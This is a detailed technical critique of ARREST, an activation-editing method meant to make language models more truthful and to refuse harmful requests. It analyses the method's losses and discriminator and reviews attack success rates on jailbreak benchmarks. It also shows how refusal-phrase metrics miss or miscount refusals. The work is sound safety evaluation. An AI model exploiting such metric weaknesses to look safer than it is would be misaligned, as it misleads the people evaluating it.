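Small datasets make the ranking less certain. MaliciousInstruct, one of the safety benchmarks, has 100 prompts, and Dasgupta and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which normally means training on 80 prompts and testing on the other 20. The 80 training prompts give 160 activations, each with 4,096 numbers in most of these models. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training activations perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. The 20 held-out prompts give 40 activations, so one error changes the accuracy by 2.5 points. If several layers score close to 100%, one or two examples could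 decide which layer ARREST edits.

### The generator and its 33 million weights

The generator is a feed-forward network with two layers and a GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, between them. The simplest form that fits the description is

$$G(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Llama-2-7B's joined vector has 4,096 numbers. If the hidden layer is equally wide, W₁ and W₂ are 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with 33,554,432 weights in total. The biases b₁ and b₂ add 8,192, which brings the total to about 33.6 million, close to the stated figure of about 33 million. The total is the same for every model in the study except Qwen2.5-7B, whose vectors have 3,584 numbers and whose generator would have about 25.7 million weights.

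In the thesis, Dasgupta puts the number of trained parameters at about 0.4% of the language model's total. That is right for an 8-billion-parameter model and slightly low for a 7-billion-parameter one. The number is small compared with full fine-tuning, but not compared with the adapters that ARE uses. A single ARREST generator is as large as 512 rank-8 LoRA adapters for matrices of this size. With 80 training prompts, the generator has more than 400,000 weights per prompt.

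The description doesn't mention a skip connection, which would make the generator add a correction to h instead of building its output from scratch. With a skip connection, the generator can begin training by changing h very little, and it keeps the content of h unless it learns to remove it. Without one, the generator starts from random weights and has to learn from only a few dozen or a few hundred examples how to reproduce whatever in h is worth keeping.

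### The adversarial loss

Dasgupta and colleagues first state the adversarial objective in a general form,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[D_f\left(G(h), \hat{h}\right)\right]$$

where D_f is an f-divergence. This is a family of measures, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, that compare the densities of two probability distributions point by point. G(h) and ĥ, however, are single vectors, and the formula doesn't say how to treat them as distributions. The obvious way is to put all the probability at one point for each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would then stay at log 2 until the two vectors coincided, as with Arjovsky and colleagues' parallel lines, and the generator would have no gradient to follow.

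Another way is to turn each vector into a distribution over its own coordinates with a softmax, which makes the numbers positive and scales them to sum to one. Dasgupta does this in a different part of the thesis, for a hallucination detector called HalluShift, but neither account of ARREST mentions this step. The expression is most likely loose notation for a divergence between the distribution of all edited activations and the distribution of all reference activations. A discriminator estimates such a divergence, and Dasgupta and colleagues describe the generator as a map between those two distributions a few lines later.

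The loss they actually train with is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(h))\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h,\hat{h}}\left[\lVert G(h) - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where D is now the discriminator. The first term rewards edits that pass as genuine, and the second, the reconstruction loss, rewards edits that land close to their partners.

### What a one-layer discriminator can detect

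The discriminator is much smaller than the generator. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as a "single-layer MLP" (a multilayer perceptron, another name for a feed-forward network). Read literally, this means that it multiplies the activation by one vector of weights, w, adds a bias and applies a sigmoid:

$$D(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

This has the same form as the probes in ITI. Some writers use "single-layer" for a network with one hidden layer, which could detect more, but the total of about 33 million parameters is too small to include a wide hidden layer. One with 4,096 units would add almost 17 million.

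Dasgupta and colleagues chose adversarial training partly because they expected it to model sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe activations. A discriminator of this form can only draw a flat boundary, and it can't detect any difference between two distributions that have the same average. This follows from the shape of its objective. Let u = w · x + b be the logit. Both log D and log(1 − D) are concave functions of u, so the average of each is at most its value at the average logit. If the edited and reference activations have the same average, they also have the same average logit, m, and the discriminator's objective is at most

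$$\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(m) + \log\left(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(m)\right) \le -\log 4$$

The discriminator can reach −log 4 by outputting 1/2 for every activation. Once the averages match, it therefore can't use the data to improve on that value, even if the two distributions have different shapes.

In theory, then, the generator could fool this discriminator by adding one constant vector to every activation, the difference between the reference average and the source average. This is a steering vector, and Li and colleagues used the same kind of difference in ITI, computed separately for each attention head. At this optimum, the adversarial term doesn't reward the generator for being more flexible than a fixed shift. The generator could also output the reference average for every prompt. A one-layer discriminator can't detect the resulting lack of variety, so the fixed reference doesn't prevent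 this kind of collapse as it normally would.

In practice, training may stop well before the averages match, and the updates along the way can still produce an edit that varies with the prompt. The gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to an edited activation x is −D(x)w, so each step pushes every edited activation in the same direction, w, in proportion to D(x). Retraining the discriminator changes w, and because the generator is nonlinear, its edits can change differently for different inputs. But only the reconstruction loss matches each source activation to a particular target, and its influence depends on λ.

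### Which vector the reconstruction loss uses

Dasgupta and colleagues use λ to explain how ARREST could produce soft refusals. They treat an activation as the sum of a content part and a misaligned part. A hard refusal suppresses both parts, while a soft refusal removes only the misaligned part. They expect a very large λ to give hard refusals copied from the reference. At intermediate values, they expect the generator to satisfy the discriminator while staying close enough to the reference to preserve content.

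The last step is hard to follow. If the reference activation is a hard refusal, and a hard refusal suppresses the content of the request, then staying close to the reference can't preserve that content, though staying close to the original activation could.

An ablation in the appendix makes the problem more serious. Dasgupta and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ with everything else fixed, and attack success consistently rose once λ exceeded 10⁻⁷. A preprint reports that truthfulness also fell, but the published text omits this claim. They say this happens because large values "over-constrain the generator towards content preservation", so it doesn't learn to move activations to the desired distribution. That explanation describes a penalty on the distance from the original activation h, but the equation in the main text and the corresponding one in Dasgupta's thesis both penalise the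 distance from the reference ĥ.

If the penalty is on the distance from ĥ, a large λ should make the edited activations resemble those of the safety-tuned model. That model usually gives stock refusals, which the attack success rate is designed to detect, so attack success should fall. If the penalty is on the distance from h, a large λ should make the generator return its input almost unchanged, and attack success should rise towards the level of the unedited model. The reported results are more consistent with a penalty on the distance from h.

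They don't rule out the first. A generator with 33 million weights could memorise the partners of 80 training activations and produce poor copies for new prompts. Even a perfect copy of ĥ might not cause a refusal, because the remaining layers belong to the base model and may respond to it differently from the safety-tuned model's layers. The paper doesn't settle the question, but checking the line that computes the squared error in the code Dasgupta and colleagues released would.

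In the toy case where each activation is a single number, the source follows N(−2, 1), and the partner of each x is x + 4, both penalties favour the same map. The figures below are average squared errors for three maps that all have the correct average output, 2, and therefore fool a one-layer discriminator.

| Map | Error against the partner | Error against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4 to every activation | 0 | 16 |
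| Output 2 for every activation | 1 | 17 |
| Reflect every activation about zero | 4 | 20 |

The difference is in the first row. The correct map has zero penalty against the partner, so increasing λ only reinforces that map. Measured against the original, the same map has a penalty of 16, and the penalty is zero only if the generator changes nothing. Increasing λ then weakens the edit, as in the ablation.

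The answer also determines what can be concluded from the ablation about adversarial training. If the penalty is measured against the partner, then with λ at 0.1 the generator is mostly doing ordinary regression from source to reference activations, and its worse results would be evidence that the discriminator helps. If the penalty is measured against the original, the same run shows only that a weak edit has a weak effect. Removing the discriminator and training on the squared error to the reference would be a clearer test, but the published ablation doesn't include it.

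### How small the best λ is

Whichever vector it uses, the reconstruction loss has very little weight at the values of λ that worked best. Suppose an edited activation is 10 away from its target. The squared distance is 100, so with λ = 10⁻⁷ the penalty is 0.00001, and its gradient has size 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 10, or 0.000002. If the discriminator is undecided, the adversarial term is about −0.69. Its gradient has size 0.5 if w has length 1, which is 250,000 times as large as the penalty's gradient.

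On these numbers, raising λ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ should make no difference, yet Dasgupta and colleagues report that results begin to worsen at 10⁻⁶. The distances may be far larger than 10, or the discriminator may reject almost every edit. The gradient of log(1 − D) shrinks with D, and in this example the two terms balance when D is about 0.000002. This would be the saturation that Arjovsky and Bottou described. AdamW, the optimiser used here, also rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so even a tiny penalty can dominate training when the adversarial gradient is smaller still. The discriminator's outputs during training would show whether it rejected almost every edit.

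If the discriminator was not saturated, the reconstruction loss contributed almost nothing at the best settings. The pairs would then have had little influence on the generator, and the ambiguity between different maps would return. The edited models still produced relevant replies, perhaps partly because of where the edit was made, since most of the information about the prompt bypasses the generator in the residual stream.

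### Running the edited model

After training, the discriminator and the reference model are no longer needed. The generator stays in the language model at the chosen layer, where Dasgupta and colleagues say it aligns hidden states in real time. They don't specify whether it edits every token of the reply or only the first. If it edits every token, as ITI does, most of the activations it receives come from positions absent from its training data. If it edits only the first, it can affect the rest of the reply only through the opening word and the information that later tokens take from that position. The released code is the place to check this too.

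It is also unclear whether activations from every input pass through the generator. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the network can "selectively intervene", but the only selection they describe is the probes' choice of a layer before training. They describe no step that checks during generation whether an activation needs correcting. Unless the code contains such a check, activations from harmless requests and from questions the model would have answered correctly pass through the generator too.

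ITI's shift can become part of a bias term and ARE's adapters can merge into the weights, but ARREST's generator can't be merged because of its GELU. The generator adds about 33.6 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.5% of the number a 7-billion-parameter model already performs.

Training also takes little compute. Dasgupta and colleagues trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data in batches of 16, which is 750 to 1,000 updates on 80 prompts. For Llama-2-7B on MaliciousInstruct, they report that training took about two to five minutes on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. This is partly because the loss depends only on activations at a single site. Once those activations are saved, training doesn't need to run the language model, whereas ARE has to run it in every round and pass gradients back through its layers. However, the loss doesn't measure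 how later layers respond to an edited activation, or what reply results.

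## ARREST on factual questions

For factual questions, ARREST takes its source and reference activations from the same base model, and only the prompt differs. Dasgupta and colleagues record the source activation h when the model reads a question alone, and the reference activation ĥ when it reads the question followed by the correct answer. In one example, the question is whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight, and the reference prompt adds that a sword is more useful.

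### What the generator can learn without the answer

When the edited model is in use, nobody supplies the answer. The generator receives only h, so it can't supply a fact that is neither in h nor in the generator's own weights. If the reconstruction loss penalises distance from ĥ, as the published equation states, the generator that minimises it is

$$G^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{h} \mid h\right]$$

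which is the average reference activation over all the questions that could have produced h. Part of ĥ is common to every prompt that already contains an answer, and this part is easy to learn. The rest depends on which answer the prompt contains, and the generator can reproduce it only as far as h predicts it. ARREST's one-layer discriminator responds to differences in averages, so it also mainly rewards the common part.

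The effect of the common part can be interpreted in two ways. Dasgupta and colleagues focus on cases where the model encodes the right answer internally but fails to produce it. They argue that when the model reads a verified answer, its activations move into a region associated with truthful generation. On this view, moving h towards that region helps the model retrieve information it already encodes.

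Alternatively, the common part may mostly reflect the form of the answers. Every reference prompt ends with a direct, usually short answer, so the generator may learn to make the model answer briefly and stop. If Dasgupta and colleagues recorded ĥ at the first generated token, as they did h, they recorded it after the answer, when the model is about to finish a reply rather than start one. Copying that state could well make replies shorter.

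Both readings could be partly right. Training a second generator on shuffled answers, so that each question is paired with the answer to a different one, could help separate them. The prompts would keep their form but the answers would no longer be correct, so an equally large gain would suggest that the original gain came from form. Another test could compare the probabilities that the edited model assigns to fixed true and false answers, which would remove the effect of reply length. Dasgupta and colleagues report neither test, so the available evidence is indirect.

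### Scoring replies by similarity

The experiments cover three models (LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Vicuna-7B) and four sets of questions. For TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which has 9,960 general-knowledge questions, the prompt is "Answer the question concisely" followed by the question. CoQA, with 7,983 questions from conversations about a text, and the English part of TyDiQA-GP (TyDiQA below), with 3,696 questions, test reading comprehension, and their prompts include a passage to answer from.

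Dasgupta and colleagues again used five-fold cross-validation. The models generated up to 64 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. The researchers scored each reply against the reference answer with BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how close two texts are in meaning, and counted the reply as true if the score exceeded 0.5.

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), an earlier paper on detecting false answers, used the same cutoff and the same four sets of questions, with nearly the same prompts. But it used the cutoff only to label replies as true or false in order to compare detectors. Dasgupta and colleagues use it to compare models and editing methods, which is riskier because a method that makes replies shorter or closer in style to the reference answers can score higher without getting more facts right.

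There is good evidence that ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words, has this problem. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people graded each of 200 answers from a Mistral model. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A language model acting as judge also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample. Repeating an answer also changed its ROUGE score, and the paper reports similar weaknesses in measures of semantic similarity, a family that includes BLEURT.

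Human grading of a few hundred ARREST replies would show how much this matters. Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form published alongside the paper, that they used no human annotators. They answer the form's question about error bars by referring to the results sections, which contain none.

### Results on three models

Dasgupta and colleagues compare ARREST with ITI and four other methods. Chain-of-Verification and Self-Reflection have the model check and revise its own answer. DoLa and Activation Decoding use the model's internal activity to adjust the probabilities of the next token. DoLa does this by comparing the predictions of later and earlier layers. The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as true.

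| Model | Questions | Unedited | Best other method | ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 13.83 | 45.43 (DoLa) | 47.00 |
| | TriviaQA | 12.55 | 46.18 (ITI) | 46.74 |
| | CoQA | 15.10 | 20.37 (ITI) | 21.59 |
| | TyDiQA | 3.50 | 16.92 (DoLa) | 17.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 21.04 | 27.84 (Self-Reflection) | 26.93 |
| | TriviaQA | 10.07 | 44.17 (Activation Decoding) | 49.20 |
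| | CoQA | 13.27 | 18.30 (DoLa) | 19.71 |
| | TyDiQA | 10.49 | 18.69 (Self-Reflection) | 22.42 |
| Vicuna-7B | TruthfulQA | 24.11 | 34.57 (Activation Decoding) | 40.40 |
| | TriviaQA | 15.02 | 29.33 (Activation Decoding) | 35.59 |
| | CoQA | 14.40 | 27.50 (DoLa) | 28.27 |
| | TyDiQA | 16.39 | 28.80 (DoLa) | 42.85 |

ARREST has the highest score in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, where Self-Reflection and Chain-of-Verification (27.10%) scored slightly higher. Every gain over the unedited model is much too large to be due to chance.

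ARREST's leads over other methods are less certain, especially on LLaMA-2-7B, where they range from 0.56 to 1.57 points. The largest, over DoLa on TruthfulQA, amounts to about 13 questions out of 817. The standard error of a score near 47% on that many questions is about 1.7 points, so the lead is within noise. Comparing the methods on the same questions can be more precise, but the lead would reach two standard errors only if their results differed on no more than about 5% of the questions. ITI is also close, at 44.31%. ARE's TruthfulQA scores aren't comparable because they come from the multiple-choice form.

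ARREST has a clearer advantage on Vicuna, where it leads by about 6 points on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and 14 on TyDiQA, but by less than 1 point on CoQA. These leads mean less if the other methods were poorly tuned, and Dasgupta and colleagues don't give the settings they used for them. The results for ITI look erratic. It raised LLaMA-2-7B's TriviaQA score by almost 34 points but LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than 5.

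### Why the unedited scores are so low

The unedited scores are surprisingly low. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent comparison of language models, lists LLaMA-2-7B at 61.1% on TriviaQA with one worked example in the prompt. Dasgupta and colleagues report 12.55% for the same model without an example, and an even lower score for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a newer and slightly larger model.

Prompting could account for much of the gap. A base model has learned only to continue text, and it may not treat "Answer the question concisely" as an instruction. It might answer and then write another question, or start an essay. A worked example shows it that a short answer should come next.

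Differences in scoring could account for more of the gap. *Llama 2* (2023) reports exact-match scores on TriviaQA, and Meta's earlier paper, *LLaMA* (2023), describes how its researchers scored the first generation of models. They cut each reply at the first line break, final dot or comma, removed articles and punctuation, and accepted a match with any answer on a list. Dasgupta and colleagues don't mention cutting replies, and their formula compares each reply with a single reference answer.

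Suppose a model is asked who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?" in the film *High Society*. It writes "Frank Sinatra", starts a new line, and fills the rest of its 64 tokens with more questions and answers. Meta's procedure would discard everything after the line break and mark the answer correct. BLEURT would compare the two-word correct answer with the model's whole output and could easily give a score below 0.5. If it did, an edit that only made the model stop after "Frank Sinatra" would change the mark from false to true.

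The reading-comprehension scores also suggest a problem with the form of the model's replies. LLaMA-2-7B scored only 3.50% on TyDiQA, or about 130 questions out of 3,696. The prompt includes the passage that contains the answer, so missing knowledge can't be the reason. The model may be poor at finding the answer in the passage, but it seems more likely that many of its replies contained the answer in a form that BLEURT scored too low.

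Two other methods, DoLa and Activation Decoding, raised LLaMA-2-7B's TriviaQA score to 42.30% and 42.57% without training on correct answers. They achieved about 30 points of ARREST's 34-point gain without reference activations, a generator or a discriminator. Since such different methods produced similar gains, the most likely explanation is that the starting score was low for a reason that is easy to fix.

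If LLaMA-2-7B can answer about 60% of TriviaQA questions with one example in its prompt, Dasgupta and colleagues are right that it has far more knowledge than its unedited score suggests. But the example would then elicit more of that knowledge than ARREST, which scores 46.74%. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs. A fair one would put worked examples in the prompt and score the replies with BLEURT, which none of the five baselines does. This omission is important because worked examples beat ITI in Li and colleagues' own comparison.

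ARREST also changes the content of some answers, not just their form. Asked whether light is a particle or a wave, LLaMA-2-7B replied that light is a wave, both unedited and with ITI. With ARREST, it replied, "It is both." All three replies are short, but only the last is correct. In another example from Dasgupta and colleagues, the unedited model denied that organic farming uses pesticides, while the edited model correctly said that it does.

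The researchers selected the examples in their appendix, and these suggest a third possibility. Five of the seven edited replies from LLaMA-2-7B open with a denial such as "No" or "Nothing". Because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, a model that became more likely to deny things would often be right without any gain in knowledge. Testing it on questions whose true answers are mostly "yes" would show whether this had happened.

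### Editors trained on other questions

Dasgupta and colleagues also trained a generator on each set of questions and tested it on the other three. The scores on the diagonal match those for LLaMA-2-7B in the main results. The first row shows the unedited model.

| Trained on | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.83 | 12.55 | 3.50 | 15.10 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.00 | 47.71 | 16.82 | 11.90 |
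| TriviaQA | 47.55 | 46.74 | 16.55 | 21.13 |
| TyDiQA | 50.25 | 46.65 | 17.80 | 11.58 |
| CoQA | 49.51 | 45.76 | 16.71 | 21.59 |

The generator trained on TyDiQA scored 50.25% on TruthfulQA, above the 47.00% of the generator trained on TruthfulQA. Dasgupta and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. The difference of about 3 points could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The test may have used only 204 questions, a quarter of the total, which would raise the standard error to about 3.5 points. Two other scores, 47.55% and 49.51%, match 97 and 101 correct answers out of 204 but no whole number out of 817. The 50.25% fits neither total, so the size of the test set remains unclear.

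The choice of training questions matters little, and this is more informative than which generator scored highest. With five-fold cross-validation, a generator trained on TruthfulQA learns from about 650 questions, mostly about misconceptions. It still raised the TriviaQA score from 12.55% to 47.71%, slightly more than a generator trained on thousands of TriviaQA questions. It can't have learned the answers to 9,960 trivia questions from those 650, so what it learned must be general, as both readings predict.

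The result also makes it unlikely that the generators learn mainly to deny things. Answers in TyDiQA are typically names, dates and short phrases from a passage, so training on them should do little to make a generator favour "No". Yet the TyDiQA generator had the highest score on TruthfulQA. This pattern fits better with generators learning to answer briefly and directly, or with a general improvement in recalling facts.

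The CoQA results are harder to explain on either reading. The generators trained on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA lowered the CoQA score from 15.10% to 11.90% and 11.58%, a loss of more than 3 points on almost 8,000 questions, which is well beyond noise. Dasgupta and colleagues still describe the transfer as showing "minimal degradation". A similar prompt format doesn't prevent the loss, because TyDiQA prompts include a passage, as CoQA prompts do. The generator trained on TriviaQA, which has no passages, raised the CoQA score to 21.13%. The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. The best layer can differ between sets of questions, and Dasgupta and colleagues don't state which layer they edited when they moved a generator from one set to another.

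## ARREST on harmful requests

For harmful requests, ARREST takes its reference activations from a safety-tuned version of the model it edits. For Llama-2-7B, for example, that version is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta made by training the base model further, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for the kinds of replies people prefer.

Learning to refuse seems easier than learning to correct facts, because nearly the same refusal works for thousands of different requests. The generator may only need to learn what the reference activations have in common.

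Training this generator requires the sibling, a model that already refuses harmful requests without any editing, so the case for ARREST depends on how the edited model refuses. A hard refusal is a stock reply that doesn't engage with the request, such as "I can't assist with that". A soft refusal declines by explaining, warning or redirecting. When Dasgupta and colleagues asked an edited model for a letter threatening someone's family, it replied that this "carries a maximum penalty of 14 years in prison". The prompt named no country, so the figure may be invented. The researchers argue that ARREST produces soft refusals even though its reference activations mostly come from hard ones, and that these replies are more useful than the sibling's.

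### The triplet loss

Dasgupta and colleagues trained two safety variants. The plain variant uses the adversarial and reconstruction losses described earlier. The contrastive variant adds a triplet loss, which compares the generator's output with a positive and a negative example. The positive example is a harmful request followed by a refusal, such as "I'm unable to help with that", and the negative example is the same request followed by the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here's what I found". They didn't build a contrastive variant for factual questions because checking the negative examples would have taken too long.

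If y = G(h) is the generator's output, and h_pos and h_neg are the activations from the two examples, the standard triplet loss with squared distances is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tri}} = \max\left(0,\; \lVert y - h_{\mathrm{pos}} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - h_{\mathrm{neg}} \rVert^2 + m\right)$$

The loss is zero once the squared distance from y to the refusal is smaller than the squared distance to compliance by at least the margin m. Until then the loss is active, and its gradient with respect to y is

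$$2(y - h_{\mathrm{pos}}) - 2(y - h_{\mathrm{neg}}) = 2(h_{\mathrm{neg}} - h_{\mathrm{pos}})$$

The output y cancels, so the gradient does not depend on it. The gradient points along h_neg − h_pos, so gradient descent moves along h_pos − h_neg. Dasgupta and colleagues derive the same gradient but give h_neg − h_pos as the direction of descent, which has the wrong sign.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with h_pos = (2, 0), h_neg = (−2, 1) and a margin of 1. The generator's output starts at (−1, 0), and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from it. The gradient is (−8, 2), so each step adds (0.8, −0.2).

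| Output | Squared distance to refusal | Squared distance to compliance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 9.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 4.88 | 4.68 | 1.20 |
| (0.6, −0.4) | 2.12 | 8.72 | 0 |

After two steps the loss is zero and the output stops moving, well short of the refusal point at (2, 0). In real training, each step changes the generator's weights rather than its output directly, so one update moves the outputs for many prompts at once. Those outputs move roughly along the average of h_pos − h_neg over the prompts whose loss is still above zero. That average is a steering vector like the one Turner and colleagues built from "Love" and "Hate".

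### Stopping early and keeping content

Dasgupta and colleagues use this gradient to explain soft refusals. They argue that the generator can keep some of the request's content instead of copying the hard refusal, because the output only has to end up on the safe side of a boundary. The example confirms that the edit stops early, but it doesn't show that it keeps content.

ARREST treats the activation of the positive example, h_pos, as a pure refusal component, and that of the negative example, h_neg, as the sum of a content component and a misaligned one. Each step along h_pos − h_neg therefore adds refusal and subtracts content and misalignment at the same rate, and nothing in the loss separates the content worth keeping from the harm.

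Suppose the second number in the example measures content, so that compliance has 1 and refusal has 0. The output started with 0 and ended at −0.4, which is lower than either. An output that starts with content, at (−1, 1), moves to (−0.2, 0.8) and stops at (0.6, 0.6). It keeps 60% of its content only because the loss reaches zero before further steps can remove the rest.

The result also depends on the size of the steps. With very small steps, the output that starts at (−1, 0) would stop as soon as it crossed the boundary, at about (−0.06, −0.24). Its squared distance would then be 4.3 to the refusal and 5.3 to compliance, which puts it almost midway between them. An output at that point could be a polite explanation of why the request is harmful or a warning followed by help, and the algebra doesn't show which is more likely.

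It also covers only the triplet loss. After that loss reaches zero, the adversarial loss still has a gradient that pushes outputs towards the sibling's activations. How far they move depends on the relative weights of the losses, but Dasgupta and colleagues don't report the margin or the contrastive variant's loss weights.

The best evidence that the edits stop partway comes from plots of the activations in two dimensions. Dasgupta and colleagues made these with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The edited activations form a cluster between the base model's and the reference's, and it is narrower than both. The researchers interpret its position as a balance between refusing and informing, and its narrowness as a sign of reliability. However, if the generator had fully succeeded at the adversarial game, its cluster would have coincided with the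 reference's. The cluster may be narrow only because the one-layer discriminator could not detect a loss of variety.

### Results on four models

The safety experiments cover four base models and four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the percentage of replies that contain none of the refusal phrases on a list, so lower is better. The ITI results are for a version that Dasgupta and colleagues adapted to safety by training its probes to distinguish the base model's activations from the sibling's.

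| Model | Requests | Unedited | Chat sibling | ITI | ARREST, plain | ARREST, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 53.00 | 0.00 | 53.00 | 30.00 | 19.00 |
| | TrustLLM | 70.35 | 12.86 | 56.98 | 52.55 | 37.39 |
| | AdvBench | 84.04 | 0.19 | 58.84 | 49.80 | 45.96 |
| | JailbreakBench | 83.00 | 3.00 | 75.00 | 54.00 | 42.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MaliciousInstruct | 26.00 | 19.00 | 22.00 | 24.00 | 10.00 |
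| | TrustLLM | 52.03 | 13.88 | 30.41 | 29.98 | 36.37 |
| | AdvBench | 43.84 | 12.30 | 31.15 | 30.69 | 27.12 |
| | JailbreakBench | 42.00 | 13.00 | 26.00 | 29.00 | 17.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 29.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 19.00 | 15.00 |
| | TrustLLM | 34.99 | 8.26 | 14.99 | 18.82 | 22.75 |
| | AdvBench | 15.19 | 0.76 | 4.81 | 5.58 | 7.69 |
| | JailbreakBench | 42.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 36.00 | 22.00 |
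| Yi-1.5-9B | MaliciousInstruct | 54.00 | 20.00 | 53.00 | 47.00 | 37.00 |
| | TrustLLM | 66.51 | 23.08 | 49.82 | 47.87 | 45.82 |
| | AdvBench | 78.27 | 28.07 | 63.08 | 50.57 | 49.61 |
| | JailbreakBench | 77.00 | 30.00 | 64.00 | 63.00 | 52.00 |

Both variants of ARREST lowered attack success in every row. On MaliciousInstruct, the contrastive variant cut LLaMA-2-7B's attack success rate from 53% to 19% and raised its share of soft refusals from 37% to 99%. A rate of 19% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, so the drop is far too large to be chance. Differences of a few points on the two 100-prompt benchmarks could easily be chance.

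The chat sibling still refused more reliably, with 0% attack success and 40% soft refusals on the same prompts. It had lower attack success than contrastive ARREST in 15 of the 16 rows. On AdvBench, where the gap is widest, the percentages work out to 1 reply out of 520 without a refusal phrase from LLaMA-2's chat sibling, 239 from contrastive ARREST and 437 from the unedited model.

These tests are also fairly mild. Dasgupta and colleagues sent the benchmarks' prompts to the models unmodified and report no automated attacks such as GCG or AutoDAN, both of which Zhang and colleagues used against ARE. They mention the contest between jailbreaks and defences as a reason for adversarial training, but the adversary in that training is a discriminator that reads activations and doesn't write prompts.

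The comparison with ITI comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because ITI's probes learn from the same two models but ITI then applies a fixed shift. Contrastive ARREST had lower attack success than ITI in 11 of the 16 rows, and plain ARREST in 10. ARREST's advantage was clear on LLaMA-2-7B, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B plain ARREST and ITI were within 3 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

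On Qwen2.5-7B, ITI had lower attack success than both ARREST variants in every test. On MaliciousInstruct it also had more soft refusals, at 90% against 85% for the contrastive variant and 79% for the plain one. Dasgupta and colleagues call ITI's improvement on this model remarkable and suggest that the model's activations encode safety in a way that linear methods can exploit. This fits the theory of the one-layer discriminator, in which training against an optimal discriminator does not push the generator to do better than a fixed shift. The results may somewhat understate ITI's performance, because they used the directions the probes learned, the weaker of Li and colleagues' two options.

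The contrastive variant beat the plain one in 13 of the 16 rows, but unlike the plain one, it has an extra loss and trains on prompts with refusals and compliant openings written into them. A steering vector computed from those same prompts would show whether the gain came from the training method or from the prompts.

### How to count a refusal

Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the chat models have lower attack success but attribute most of the difference to the metric. The metric counts a reply as a successful attack unless it contains one of more than 200 refusal phrases. RLHF models reliably use these phrases, but a reply that explains the legal penalty for a threat may contain none of them.

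Matching against a list of phrases can miss many refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a paper on biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. A 31-phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, most of them indirectly worded, though 93% of the replies it flagged were real refusals. If ARREST's list had the same error rates, the 54% of contrastive replies on AdvBench that contain a refusal phrase would imply a true refusal rate of about 89%. Attack success for LLaMA-2-7B would then be about 11% instead of 46%. This rough correction probably overstates the refusal rate, because ARREST's list is more than six times as long and should miss fewer refusals. Even so, 11% is far above the 0.19% for the model's chat version.

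Phrase matching can also mistake compliance for refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that a reply may contain a refusal phrase and still comply, so it reports results under both a phrase list and a language model judge. ARREST's 64-token limit adds to this problem, because a reply that opens with a warning and turns to the task 70 tokens later would look like a refusal to any judge that saw only the first 64 tokens.

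Dasgupta and colleagues report a second metric, the soft refusal rate. It is the share of replies that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, classifies as indirect or explanation-based refusals that don't rely on a stock phrase. By this measure, contrastive ARREST beat the chat sibling on every model and benchmark.

The published numbers don't fit that definition. On MaliciousInstruct, 81% of LLaMA-2-7B's replies with contrastive ARREST contained a refusal phrase, and the judge classed 99% as soft refusals, so at least 80% were both. The chat version of the model used a refusal phrase in every reply, yet the judge classed 40% of them as soft. The judge seems to have counted any refusal with some explanation as soft, whether or not it included a stock phrase. The defence of the attack success figures is also weaker, at least on MaliciousInstruct, because the phrase list matched most of ARREST's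 refusals there.

Together, however, the two metrics are more informative than either alone. They set limits on the share of replies that neither one counts as a refusal. This share can't exceed the attack success rate or the share of replies that aren't soft refusals, and it can't be less than attack success minus the soft refusal rate. The limits for LLaMA-2-7B, in percent, are:

| Requests | Unedited | Chat sibling | ARREST, contrastive |
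|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.00 to 53.00 | 0 | 0 to 1.00 |
| TrustLLM | 22.24 to 51.89 | 0 to 12.86 | 0 to 24.70 |
| AdvBench | 69.23 to 84.04 | 0 to 0.19 | 0 to 19.62 |
| JailbreakBench | 52.00 to 69.00 | 0 to 3.00 | 0 to 6.00 |

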